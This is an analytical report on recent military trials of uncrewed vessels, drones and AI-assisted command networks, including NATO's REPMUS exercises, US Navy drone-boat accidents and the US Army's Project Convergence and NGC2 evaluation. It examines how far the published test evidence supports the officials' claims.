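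Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, complained at FUSE about "innovation theatre", in which a company stages an impressive demonstration but the technology never reaches real use. The organisers answered that they had tested whether products worked together and were practical. Vandier said the experiment had shown that different makers' products could form working systems, and he called on governments and companies to take the next steps.

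That answer is fair but incomplete. Connecting rival companies' equipment is difficult and few firms would do it alone, but Vandier's complaint was about what happens after an experiment, which the experiment cannot settle by itself. FUSE also had some features of a show, including an industry marketplace and two days for senior visitors, though the guests included the people who decide what armies buy. In its invitation, NATO (2026) promised them the operational evidence needed for adoption decisions. NATO calls the work experimentation, not procurement, so those decisions remain with its members.

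The Brussels Times reported that Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, who chairs NATO's Military Committee, expects units on the eastern flank to have a working sensor-to-weapon chain against drone swarms in 2027, spanning several countries' systems. When he spoke, NATO had not yet assessed the findings from October or agreed on the next steps.

In late May, after drones had crossed into Latvia, the country was preparing to send mobile teams with interceptor drones to the Russian border, according to *Latvia sends mobile intercept units to Russian border* (Ruitenberg, 2026). By October, interceptors at several points along the border had moved from trials to combat duty, according to Kaspars Pudāns, the commander of Latvia's armed forces. The March tests at Sēlija may have helped, but the incursions seem to have driven the decision, which came before the Crucibles in June, August and October. Pudāns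 said he would never claim that the interceptors could shoot down every drone at the border. Drones were getting faster, flying at more varied heights and increasingly arriving in groups.

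## Naval drone trials off Portugal, in the Gulf and in the Baltic

Navies test drones in two main ways. In an exercise off Portugal every September, engineers try out equipment, and naval staffs then use it in staged operations. In the Gulf and the Baltic, crews have used drones on real patrols and learned from the results. An exercise can give clearer evidence because its organisers know what the drones should find. If they hide ten dummy mines and the drones find eight, they know the drones missed two. Patrols test drones in real seas among real ships, but nobody knows how many smugglers the drones missed.

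### Experiment, then evaluation

The Portuguese Navy runs REPMUS (Robotic Experimentation and Prototyping with Maritime Unmanned Systems) around the Tróia peninsula, south of Lisbon. The site has sheltered water for early tests and open Atlantic for harder ones, according to Shephard's *Can Portugal solve NATO’s uncrewed systems development challenge?* Participation grew from five countries in 2018 to more than 25 in 2023.

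At REPMUS, engineers and sailors develop systems and test whether they can work together. At Dynamic Messenger, a NATO exercise, naval staffs give uncrewed systems operational tasks alongside warships and work out the tactics this requires. For example, the engineers of an underwater mine-hunting drone might use REPMUS to check that it can send its findings to another country's software. At Dynamic Messenger, a commander might need those findings within two hours to choose a convoy's route, and discover that the drone takes six hours to provide them.

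Some systems have already been tested before they reach REPMUS. *Navy Command Co-Hosts Information Sessions to Encourage U.S. Participation* (Carnicelli, 2026) reports that Alan Jaeger, who coordinates American participation, told companies they must bring mature, already tested technology. Other entrants bring prototypes, including the German arms company Rheinmetall, which tested several for harbour defence in 2025.

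The organisers combined the two exercises for the first time in September 2025, according to NCIA (2025). The European Defence Agency's *EDA, NATO enable real-world testing of unmanned systems* reports that 24 countries took part, with about 300 uncrewed platforms. Combining the exercises let naval staffs use new equipment within weeks of the engineers' tests, on the same network. But it also left engineers very little time to repair a fault and repeat the test before the operational phase. The organisers do not mention in their accounts any score that a system had to reach to move from one phase to the next.

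NATO's special forces command runs a smaller, linked experiment called Bold Machina. In 2025 it brought more than 150 people to Den Helder in the Netherlands. Twenty-six companies tested equipment in Lisbon in September 2026 in three scenarios: coordinated attacks using shared data, passive defence against drones, and protection of undersea infrastructure. General Tony Turner, the command's deputy commander, said the team was processing months of data in days, according to ABC Color's *Un ejercicio de la OTAN convierte Lisboa en el laboratorio* (2026). Reaching conclusions takes longer. For the September 2025 event, researchers planned to deliver their final report in the first quarter of 2026.

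### Mines, cables and harbours

To hunt mines, a vehicle scans the seabed with sonar, and software or a person picks out objects that look like mines. Another vehicle or a diver then inspects each object, and the team destroys any real mines. If an area holds ten mines and 500 rocks of similar size, software that recognises 90% of mines and mistakes 5% of rocks for mines will report nine mines and 25 rocks. The team must then inspect 34 objects, and the mine that the software missed remains. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *European navies test new drone tech for undersea operations* that drones are meant to keep divers away from this work, but some cases still need people.

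Floating mines are a different problem because they drift. In 2025, NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) brought an aircraft to Portugal with onboard software that recognises them. The centre also demonstrated Mainsail, a program that combines data from several sources and alerts operators when a ship near a seabed cable behaves oddly, according to CMRE's *Interoperability Technology Demonstrations*. Mainsail is a decision-support system, so a person still has to judge whether a ship that slows down over a cable is fishing, has engine trouble or is about to cut it. Organisers can order a ship to act suspiciously in an exercise, but a real saboteur will try to look normal.

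Two groups of drone boats simulated a swarm attack on 25 September 2025 as practice for protecting coastal infrastructure. The US Navy sent three Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), speedboats about five metres long, to disrupt the attackers. Edy (2025), in *CTF-66 showcases RAS capabilities with partners in Portugal-led unmanned systems demonstration*, says the event tested and validated the boats' ability to protect infrastructure, but does not report how many attackers got through.

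The exercise also tests whether countries can use one another's vehicles. The NATO standard STANAG 4817 defines a common way for control systems to exchange orders and data with drones. In 2025, more than 200 platforms and sensors connected through CMRE's network, which handled several thousand messages a minute. Much of this traffic reported positions, courses and sightings. Sharing those is easier than letting one country steer another's vessel, which the AUKUS partners did at Maritime Big Play. Physical differences also make it harder to share vehicles. Underwater vehicles from different countries use different batteries and chargers, according to the European Defence Agency.

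Defense News (2025) reported that organisers jammed signals every day between 5 and 6 p.m. A fixed hour prevents jamming from ruining other teams' tests and makes it easy to compare results with and without it. But crews who know when the jamming will start can prepare for it, so jamming some missions without warning would be more revealing.

### When Ukraine led the opposing force

Ukrainian and Swedish drone boats had already played the enemy at REPMUS in 2024, according to Janes. In 2025 Ukraine's navy planned and commanded the whole opposing force, which included American, British and Spanish units. A briefing listed 61 drones, 57 uncrewed boats and one ground vehicle. The 61 drones were probably just the aircraft. Some reports give 61 as the total, but Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 100.

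A Ukrainian participant told the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that this force won all five scenarios, which included attacks on ports and convoys. Kovalchuk (2026), in *How Ukraine "sank" NATO frigate with drones during military exercises*, reports that the force hit one NATO frigate enough times to have sunk it in a real battle. The participant said the defenders didn't even see the force's weapons. Five minutes after the attack on the frigate, they asked in a shared chat whether it was ever going to start.

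Umpires judged the results, partly from camera recordings. A drone boat scored a hit if it locked on to a ship before the crew detected it, and the crew scored an interception by photographing the drone first, according to Forsal's *Nawet nie wiedzieli, że już są "zatopieni". "Czerwoni" Ukrainy rozgromili flotę NATO*. These rules measure which side sees the other first, so the result is fairly good evidence that the ships were bad at spotting drone boats, but weak evidence of how many ships would have sunk. A real crew might still have shot or jammed a boat that it noticed late, and photographing a boat does not show that the crew could have stopped it. NATO confirmed Ukraine's leading role, but the claim of five wins comes from the winning side.

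Late detection is dangerous because drone boats are fast. At 40 knots, a boat covers ten kilometres in about eight minutes. A crew that first sees it at two kilometres has 97 seconds to identify it, decide and fire.

Captain Valter de Bulha Almeida of the Portuguese Navy, who led the defenders, said that developing tactics mattered more than who won. According to Rozouvan, Dee and White in *Special Report*, he also stressed recording the exercise so that the actions could be reproduced. A navy can use such a recording to repeat the attack against a new sensor and find out whether the crew would have had more warning. NATO credited the Ukrainians with helping it develop new tactics but did not publish them.

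### What the 2026 edition showed

The next REPMUS ran from 31 August to 25 September 2026. NATO (2026) counted more than 3,700 participants, 300 uncrewed systems and representatives of 36 navies, though the Portuguese Navy had announced just over 1,500 participants. It is unclear whether Dynamic Messenger was again part of the event.

In one scenario, up to 30 drone boats and aircraft escorted a Portuguese frigate on patrol, and more than 60 attacked it. Nordic and Baltic countries ran the opposing force together with Ukraine. Their aircraft found the frigate and guided the boats towards it, but did not attack. Escorts could help with the problem of 2025 because they can watch the sea well beyond the ship, but the organisers did not discuss the outcome at the time, according to *REPMUS 26* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether the escorts made a difference.

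Most of the published results concern connections between systems. Nine command systems shared one picture of the area. Ukraine's defence ministry reported that its battlefield software, DELTA, had connected to everything that broadcast data in the STANAG 4817 format, with no integration failures. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajina se do NATO dostala zadními vrátky* (2026) points out that the ministry has an interest in a good result.

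The European Defence Agency also showed that MARSUR, the EU's maritime surveillance network, could exchange live data with NATO. It is using the result to support a funding request to make the network more secure, according to The Brussels Times' *EU maritime surveillance test links NATO and nations in real-time breakthrough* (2026). This is one of the few REPMUS results that lead directly to a named decision, though the decision is about a network rather than a drone.

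### Task Force 59 and learning on patrol

The US Navy set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain in September 2021 to bring drones and AI into its operations in the Middle East. Its equipment included Saildrones, which can stay at sea for months, and fast drone boats. These vessels send images and other data to a shared network, where software helps analyse them. In a 2022 exercise, uncrewed vessels identified training targets and reported them to command centres ashore, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). The Navy said the extra sensors could help it position crewed ships to respond faster. Software can monitor empty water continuously, but a person still has to decide whether a contact warrants sending a ship.

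In late 2022 the task force held Digital Horizon, a three-week event in Bahrain at which companies connected new drones and AI software to its network. The event was closer to discovery than to a formal test, because the Navy wanted to learn which products would be useful. The Navy also expected to have 20 drone boats of its own in the region and wanted partner countries to contribute 80 more to a shared network (Eckstein, 2022, *Navy boosting USV presence, network capability in Middle East*).

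The task force reached full operational capability in January 2023, after several large multinational exercises and more than 30,000 hours of drone operations, according to Al Jazeera's *القوة 59.. وحدة في البحرية الأمريكية ذاتية التشغيل*. Three or four vessels at sea all year would log as many hours. The total is good evidence of endurance, but it does not show how many ships the drones missed or how many alarms were false. The Navy could measure both by sending its own boats through a patrol area without telling the people watching the screens when. It could also compare the drones' reports with the positions that merchant ships broadcast, but smugglers often switch their transmitters off.

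### Task Force X in the Baltic

NATO began a similar effort, Task Force X Baltic, in January 2025 after a series of incidents involving seabed infrastructure. Allied Command Transformation invited bids on 14 January, and the first four drone boats were on patrol in March, according to Naval News' *NATO ACT deploys unmanned vehicles for surveillance in the Baltic Sea*. In June, the task force expanded to more than 70 systems in the air, on the surface and underwater. They monitored narrow sea passages and undersea infrastructure for three weeks and tracked hundreds of vessels a day. NATO also used the patrols as a demonstration by streaming live data from them to its summit in The Hague.

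NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) published two measures that most trials lack: availability and relative cost. The systems had an average availability of 75% for eight hours a day. If that means each system was usable for three-quarters of an eight-hour day, it provided six hours of watch, and keeping one on watch around the clock would take at least four systems. The uncrewed vessels cost a third as much as comparable coverage by frigates, but this figure depends on what counts as comparable, because a frigate can also work all night, defend itself and send sailors aboard a suspicious ship.

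The patrols helped improve the exercises. CMRE fed live data from drones in the Baltic into CWIX, NATO's annual test of command software. It then tried the resulting version of STANAG 4817 at Dynamic Messenger in September. Researchers could therefore correct the standard using real traffic before 200 systems depended on it.

Sweden has since set up its own Task Force X programme, and NATO has been working to speed up purchases. The Arctic successor, Task Force X-Arctic, follows a more gradual plan. It began off Iceland in June 2026, continued at REPMUS in Portugal in September, and was due to move to Norway in late November. Two smaller experiments and a final demonstration are to follow by summer 2027, according to Future Warfare Magazine's *NATO’s Task Force X-Arctic delineates upcoming tests & demonstrations*. Portugal was suitable for checking that the systems could exchange data, but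 not for testing how they cope with ice, darkness and poor satellite coverage.

### Two accidents off California

In April 2025 the US Navy's drone-boat office celebrated a successful demonstration of the software that controlled boats made by BlackSea, which builds the GARC. Two accidents followed within about three months.

On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

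In July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, a Corsair made by Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit it at speed and flew over its deck. Jeans reports for Reuters that a person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

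After the June accident, the Navy stopped the activity for a safety review and added procedures. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused an almost $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The public evidence does not establish that its software caused either accident. The Pentagon also put the drone-boat office under review. By then, BlackSea was building dozens of boats a month, and the Pentagon was planning bulk purchases through its Replicator programme.

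### Which earlier test could have caught the faults?

Engineers could have looked for the towing fault most safely beside a pier, by tying up the boat, connecting the outside software and sending the boat stray commands while it was set up for towing. A hazard review, like the one that found 50 problems in the Pentagon's uncrewed aircraft project, might have led to an even simpler fix, such as a physical switch to disconnect the engine before anyone attaches a rope. Trials of the boat's missions would probably not have revealed the fault, because towing is not part of a mission.

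Testers could have simulated the collision by running the real control software for both boats, stopping one without warning and checking whether the other avoided it. They would also have had to delay and drop some messages, because a simulator with perfect communication would not reproduce the kind of breakdown that the Reuters source described. They could then have tested whether a real boat avoided a virtual one, so that a mistake would cause no damage.

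Better procedures might also have helped. At 22 knots, a boat travels 113 metres in ten seconds, so people repairing one boat have little time to notice another. If every boat stopped automatically when one went silent, safety would not depend on someone noticing. The Navy has disclosed little about its earlier tests, so it may have tried some of these checks without reproducing the faults. Live trials are meant partly to find faults, but these two appeared where they could injure someone, one of them at an event designed as a showcase.

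### Drone boats at war

In March 2026, the Pentagon confirmed that GARCs were patrolling as part of the US war against Iran. They had spent more than 450 hours under way and covered over 2,200 nautical miles, according to Military Times' *US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* (2026). They averaged about five knots, so the patrols are weak evidence of how the boats behave at high speed near other vessels, as in the July collision. Even 450 hours without a serious failure would rule out only failure rates above about one per 150 hours. Another GARC had recently broken down during a failed test in the region, according to a source briefed on it.

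In June 2026, the commander of the unit that operated the GARC said, "We are at the beginning." The craft's first live-fire exercise took place off Hawaii on 17 July, months after those patrols.

The Corsair, the model that stalled in 2025, reached combat sooner. In June 2026, a Corsair operated by Task Force 59 picked up two US Army pilots whose helicopter had crashed off Oman and carried them to a place where another helicopter could collect them. On 12 July, three Corsairs struck a maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). Public accounts do not make clear how much of either mission the boats carried out autonomously. Because the facility was a fixed target, the strike shows that the boats could reach a known position in wartime, but not that they could pick out an enemy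 ship among fishing boats.

Other drones have failed on patrol. In September Iran said it had captured an American underwater vehicle that had malfunctioned. US Central Command described it as an older model without sensitive data. Joshua Tallis of the Center for Naval Analyses told Military Times that drones at sea are still best suited to surveillance, and that there is not yet enough evidence that their use for strikes has really changed. A Corsair costs about $1.1 million by public estimates, and Tallis said the military still has to work out when a drone has done enough to justify losing it.

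## Project Convergence and the US Army's new command network

The US Army tests drones together with the network meant to connect them to commanders and artillery. It does this mainly through Project Convergence, a series of experiments that began in 2020 with about 500 people in the Arizona desert. The latest, Capstone 6, brought nearly 10,000 people to Fort Irwin in California in July 2026, where they faced an opposing force that could choose its own moves.

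### From a timed relay to a free fight

The 2020 event involved only the Army and focused on the time between identifying a target and firing at it. Troops at Yuma Proving Ground sent target data to another site for processing. After they got it back, a gun, a drone or a ground vehicle engaged the target. The Congressional Research Service (2021) wrote that the sequence "supposedly" took 20 seconds. This kind of relay is fastest when everyone knows in advance which target will appear and which weapon will fire, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly the Army could shoot in a battle.

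In 2021 the Army worked through a list of set scenarios, the seventh being an AI-supported attack by vehicles. It planned to add allies in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Project Convergence*. Capstone 4, which included the 2024 AUKUS trial, still split capabilities into separate events. Defense One's *Army’s latest networked-warfare experiment ‘took back’ Fort Irwin* (2025) reports that Capstone 5 was the first to put everything into one scenario, in which American forces retook Fort Irwin from an enemy. The organisers still arranged the fighting there in three scenes. In the last, troops defended ground they had seized earlier, so the plan presumably needed the attack to succeed.

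| Event | People | Technologies | Partner countries | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 500 | – | None | Timed relay from target to weapon |
| Capstone 4, 2024 | Over 4,000 | Over 200 | Six | Separate events for different capabilities |
| Capstone 5, 2025 | Over 6,000 | – | Five at Fort Irwin | One scenario in three arranged scenes |
| Capstone 6, 2026 | Nearly 10,000 | Over 90 | Four | Ten days with a free-playing opponent |

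In *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026), Colonel Shaun Conlin, who helped run Capstone 6, explained the change. He said strictly controlled experiments are good for gradual improvement but sometimes give too little feedback on whether a new system can withstand combat.

After 2024, the number of technologies fell by more than half while the number of people more than doubled, which should have produced more evidence about each technology. The Army had always screened the technologies. *Transforming DOD* (Murch 2024) reports that before Capstone 4, a review board and laboratory tests removed many that were immature or did not fill a real need. By 2026 the Army had added a condition. David Meyer, an Army official who helps choose the equipment, said the first question about a new sensor was now whether it could connect to the Army's new command network.

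### What the network does

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace separate computer systems for artillery, supplies and airspace. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes its three main parts. A transport layer moves data by radio, satellite or private 5G, a data layer stores and shares it, and an application layer holds the programs that soldiers use.

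Suppose a soldier sees an enemy vehicle and marks it on a tablet. The report goes to the data layer, where an artillery program can use it to calculate how to aim a gun and an airspace program can check for friendly aircraft in the shell's path. Nobody has to copy the position between systems. In the 4th Infantry Division, the first to use the full network, a fire support officer then sends the mission to the guns. AI tools help recognise targets, predict which supplies units will need and plan missions. NGC2 is therefore mostly a decision-support system. The shared data layer is its main strength but also a risk, because a wrong position there can reach every program at once.

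Heininger (2025), in *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*, reports that the Army demonstrated an early version of the network, Next-Generation C2, to its chief of staff at Capstone 4, and that soldiers ran a "proof of principle" a year later. That test involved a battalion. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril almost $100 million to build a version for the whole 4th Infantry Division in time for Capstone 6. Lockheed Martin led a parallel effort with the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii.

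### Ivy Sting and Ivy Mass

The 4th Infantry Division prepared for Capstone 6 with five exercises called Ivy Sting and a larger one called Ivy Mass. At Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025, new artillery software arrived on a Sunday night. Soldiers trained on it the next day and used it to fire live shells that afternoon (Heininger, 2025, *‘It’s about lethal formations’*).

Later that week they fired alongside a crew using the old artillery software, which dates from 1995. Anduril reported 26 live missions and said its system fired in seconds while the other team struggled with delays. But the old software ran on old communications equipment and the new software on new equipment, so the comparison could not show how much of the improvement came from the software. Testers could have found out by running the old software over the new radios. Even 26 missions without a failure would rule out only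 failure rates above about 11%.

The third exercise, in December, was more revealing because the software could not calculate some of the missions in a demanding artillery test. One soldier called what remained an "admin shoot", meaning that it met a formal requirement without being realistic training, according to The Washington Times (2025). The division achieved 11 of its 13 critical objectives. Its commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the exercise "massively successful" and pointed out that the missing code was not due until January. That date is a fair defence of the schedule, and trying a task early is a good way to find the software's limits. But the score of 11 out of 13 gives every objective equal weight, even though calculating fire missions is the main purpose of artillery software.

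Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026) reports that an Army howitzer fired at a target using Marine Corps data in February 2026. The last Ivy Sting, in March, extended the network from division headquarters down to companies. Ivy Mass followed in May, with the full system in two brigades, a live opposing force and a team that attacked the network with jamming and cyber operations. Bailey and Walker's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (2026) describes goals that included shortening the time from detection to decision and reducing mental strain on soldiers, but it gives no measurements.

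### "Very high risk"

In an internal memo of 5 September 2025, nine days before the first Ivy Sting, Army technology official Gabriele Chiulli judged the prototype a "very high risk". He wrote that any authorised user could open every program and all the data, whatever their clearance. The system also kept no record of what users did, so an enemy who got in might stay there unnoticed. The platform hosted outside companies' programs that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report.

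A live-fire exercise could not have exposed these faults, because a howitzer fires the same way whether or not the software records who gave the order. Executive Gov reported that Chiulli also blamed a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

Anduril said that the memo was out of date and that the company had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Its partner, Palantir, said nobody had found flaws in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, said the memo had helped the Army rank and reduce the weaknesses. In December, Congress was considering withholding half of the programme's development money until the Army reported on its funding plans, according to The Washington Times (2025). Lawmakers also wanted the National Security Agency to certify the encryption.

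By summer 2026 the Army was scanning each program's code and assessing its risks before admitting it to the network, and the Army's cyber command was running its own assessments alongside the exercises. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that in one recent test, monitoring software detected a program behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while people investigated. Automatic isolation is a sensible protection, but it also needs testing for false alarms, because isolating a healthy artillery program during a battle could be as harmful as an attack.

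Security also had to be practical for soldiers. An earlier version of the tablet software made them type long passwords repeatedly while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the companies to let soldiers log in once, with other checks running in the background. Those checks now matter more, because an enemy may capture a tablet that is already logged in. Officials have explained how they look for such weaknesses, but they have not published a new risk rating to compare with Chiulli's.

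### Ten days in the Mojave

Capstone 6 ran from 20 to 29 July 2026. The 4th Infantry Division fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy for units visiting Fort Irwin. British, Australian, Canadian and New Zealand troops formed a multinational brigade that worked with an American battalion. Fewer countries took part than in 2024, but this was the first Capstone at which allied ground forces manoeuvred together live.

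Even 10,000 people produce less data than a corps at war, so a simulation team of more than 100 added neighbouring American divisions, higher-level units and more enemies. Its computers sent messages through NGC2 as if real units had written them, and the team could increase the traffic as needed. This was a cheap way to test whether the network could carry the load. But Lieutenant Colonel Charles Timm, who led the team, said it was still working out how to simulate jammed and unreliable networks. The simulated units probably reported more reliably than real ones would have.

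The live troops did face jamming, which disrupted the video from some small drones until soldiers flew them above the jammers' reach. A larger Shadow drone kept its connection through one attempt to disrupt it. Colonel Jim Howard, head of the British Army's trials group, said the jamming had helped commanders find the limits of new systems and ways to operate without reliable communications. The temperature reached 50.5°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*.

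In Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, Ellis said the shared map of friendly troops and suspected enemy positions really worked, letting the division fire and move faster. The drones also had successes. On the first day, Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair's platoon had one armoured vehicle left after the enemy "destroyed" two others. The platoon launched a drone from a corner of the valley and knocked out passing vehicles without giving away its position. A scripted scenario might never have put the platoon in that situation.

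### Heat, range and weight

Breaking Defense (2026) reported that some of the Starlink satellite terminals overheated. Soldiers found that a T-shirt soaked in ice water cooled an antenna enough for it to work. Ellis took this as evidence that the Army may not always need expensive hardened equipment, but the method requires ice and cannot cool a drone in flight. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, who flew Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone, said it would overheat if it stayed in the air too long. Anduril had given soldiers a "cheat sheet" on what to do. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* reported that the company said it was speeding up changes to procedures, software and cooling. A water-cooled drone called the Perimeter 8 worked day and night, which suggests that overheating depended on design as well as climate.

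Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range as more than 12 miles, but Bennett had flown it less than half that far. Other soldiers also reported flying much shorter distances than the makers advertise. The drones shared the sky with the division's other aircraft, so soldiers had only short periods to fly and chose to make more flights over shorter distances. In many cases they did not test the full range, so their reports do not prove that the advertised figures are wrong.

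Terrain also limited the connection between antenna and drone. If a ridge one kilometre from the antenna rises 100 metres above it, a drone five kilometres away must fly more than 500 metres above the antenna to stay in its line of sight. The scouts had trained on flatter ground in Colorado. At Fort Irwin they sometimes had to carry an antenna uphill to recover a connection, which could have exposed their position.

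Soldiers had to carry the drone equipment on top of their weapons, radios, food and water. On their first day, one team tried to take a drone's case and 11 batteries up to an observation post. "Everyone was drained," said Specialist Christopher Frank. The team settled on two batteries, which would provide less than a fifth of the flying time if each battery lasts equally long. A recommended load for another drone, the Rogue 1, weighs around 30 pounds. That weight may look acceptable on a specification sheet but be too much for a soldier who has to carry it uphill with everything else.

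Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2, and some kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. It was also unclear which drones were connected to the network. Anduril said the Bolt-M was, but the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed either thought the drones they tested were not connected or did not know.

Both accounts could be true if the drone sent data automatically and nobody told its operator. But the confusion could cause mistakes. An operator who does not know the drone is reporting a tank may also report it by radio, so headquarters may count it twice. If headquarters wrongly believes the drone is connected, it may take an empty map to mean the area is clear. The network's records should show which drones sent data, though not what their operators understood.

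The military required a person to take part in each of the Bolt-M's AI-assisted decisions, according to DefenseScoop. Soldiers identified targets from the drone's video, and Bennett wanted better optics. Anduril replied that better sensors are often heavy or expensive, and that the Bolt-M is built to explode. That is a reasonable design choice, but the less clearly soldiers can see a target, the less their approval protects against hitting the wrong one.

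### Observers, interviews and logs

More than 100 assessors followed the units and collected numbers and opinions. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is independent of the developers, concentrated on NGC2. Its evaluators asked soldiers about their experience and compared the answers with data from the network. If a soldier complained that a program kept freezing, they could look for the cause in the program's digital records. Other observers recorded practical lessons, such as how many batteries to leave behind, including for equipment that was not connected to NGC2.

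The command calls this approach a Continuous Evaluation Campaign. In the older sequence, the contractor tested a system, then the government ran developmental tests and finally an operational test, and the last report often arrived too late to affect the design. *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* (Gaydon and Barrett, 2026), written by two of the command's leaders, describes how evaluators now start with the decisions Army leaders have to make. They use suitable data from any source, including companies and ordinary training, and share results throughout development. They aim to deliver first results within seven days of an event and a full report within 60.

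The main example is the SGT STOUT, an armoured vehicle that carries anti-aircraft missiles. The Army identified the need for it in 2018 and began developmental testing in 2020. Four units received early versions in 2022. Evaluators then watched the units use them in exercises that were already scheduled, including one at Fort Irwin in 2024, to prepare for a decision on full production in the 2026 financial year. The exercises trained the soldiers and gave the evaluators realistic data without the cost of a separate test.

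Gaydon and Barrett say the vehicle reached its first units in four years, a process that used to take seven to 15. But the four years cover only the time to first delivery, and much of the operational evidence came later. The example also applies imperfectly to NGC2, because a missile vehicle stays much the same from one exercise to the next, while more than 60 companies were changing NGC2's parts between events.

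The campaign also takes a new approach to safety. Evaluators describe a system's hazards, the precautions and the remaining risk rather than just passing or failing it, and a commander decides whether to go ahead. This lets soldiers try equipment earlier, but makes the outcome depend more on how much risk that commander will accept. The command has also merged the two organisations that might each have written a report on NGC2. Developers should get a single report sooner, but without a second team that might notice what the first missed.

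### New operators and absent vendors

The organisers kept company staff out of the training area so that soldiers would have to fight without them, as they might in a war. But many soldiers were new to the equipment. Joe Ailinger, a spokesman for Teledyne, which makes the Rogue 1, said the company had very little time to train them, and that it was hard to tell operator error from a technical fault.

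Corporal Emiliano Lopez reported that the Rogue 1 took up to ten minutes to assemble and pack away, and that it had a 30-second delay. Ailinger called the delay "suspect" and asked what had gone wrong. Both had a stake in the answer, and an engineer watching at the time might have settled the disagreement in minutes.

Suppose new operators fail on 30% of flights and experienced ones fail on 10% with the same drone. If the Army tests only new operators, it will measure the 30% rate but will not learn that training could remove two-thirds of the failures. It could find out by giving both groups the same task, or by retesting the same soldiers after a month of practice. The 30% figure is still useful because it is the failure rate the Army would see if it issued the drone in a hurry.

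The Ivy events had the opposite bias because engineers worked beside the soldiers and corrected problems quickly. The network may have looked better than it would have without their help. A change in performance between Ivy Mass and Capstone 6 could therefore come from the heat, the opponent, the new users or the absence of those engineers.

Free play makes such causes even harder to separate, because the two sides never fight the same battle twice. The division also had no comparison group using the old command systems, which Ellis had decided not to bring. Brigadier Karen Peek, a British commander, said an opponent who could act freely had made the exercise more demanding than a scripted simulation. A more demanding exercise helps reveal weaknesses, but it cannot establish how much NGC2 sped up decisions. Records from other divisions that fought the same regiment with older systems might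 provide a rough baseline.

### A verdict on the last day

On 29 July, while the equipment was still in the desert, Army leaders announced that NGC2 was "ready to scale". Ellis called it "functional but not optimized", according to DVIDS's *Army leaders*, an official release. In August, the evaluators told DefenseScoop that the Army was still working on the results and they had nothing to share yet. They said that companies were fixing software problems between events and that soldiers had more capable systems each time.

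The two statements are compatible if "ready to scale" meant that leaders were willing to accept the remaining risk. Dan Driscoll, the Army secretary, argued that the greatest danger was moving too slowly. Leaders had watched the network develop for ten months and could have seen early findings from the field. But the announcement came before even the seven-day results were due, so it can't count as a finding of the evaluation.

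The Army had already made some of the largest decisions. In May it planned to equip all 11 active divisions within five years, at two or three a year (Smith, *US Army to Roll Out Next-Gen C2 to All Divisions*, 2026). On 22 June it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, citing the Ivy events and the exercises in the Pacific (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). Capstone 6 could still affect which programs, radios and drones would go forward, and officials said that some parts might not, but it was much less likely to stop the whole network.

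If the evaluators kept to their 60-day target, they finished the full report by 27 September. On 30 September, the Army awarded Anduril $162.8 million to continue work on the data layer, under a contract that could grow to $1.8 billion. It also announced $93.6 million for nine companies to write programs, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). The evaluation may have informed these awards, but no public version appears to have come out by early December.

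By October the Army was delivering the software to I Corps, which commands troops across the Indo-Pacific. The corps's units may be thousands of miles apart, so a desert exercise inside one training area is limited evidence of how well the network will serve them. The 25th Infantry Division's exercises are more relevant because in May they connected sensors, weapons and airspace control in Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States, although the division was mainly testing the data layer.

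The Army wants the whole corps to have NGC2 by the end of September 2027. Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, the corps commander, said the pace would depend on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). The Army had requested nearly $4 billion for the network for the 2027 financial year, and Congress had not yet settled the defence bill.

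## Experiments with AI that advises commanders

Many programs on the Army's new command network, like those in NATO's Next Generation Targeting, are decision-support systems. Their advice has no effect until someone acts on it, so testers have to study the person and the program together, whereas they can judge a drone by where it flies and what it hits.

Testing an advisory program alone can show a large improvement even when the program and the officers who check its plans do slightly worse as a team. Suppose the program gets 10% of its plans wrong and the officers catch 80% of those errors, so 2% of all plans are wrong and still get through. A new version gets only 3% wrong, but the officers come to trust it and catch just 20% of its errors, so 2.4% get through. Timing the team can also mislead, because a fast answer scores equally well whether it is right or wrong.

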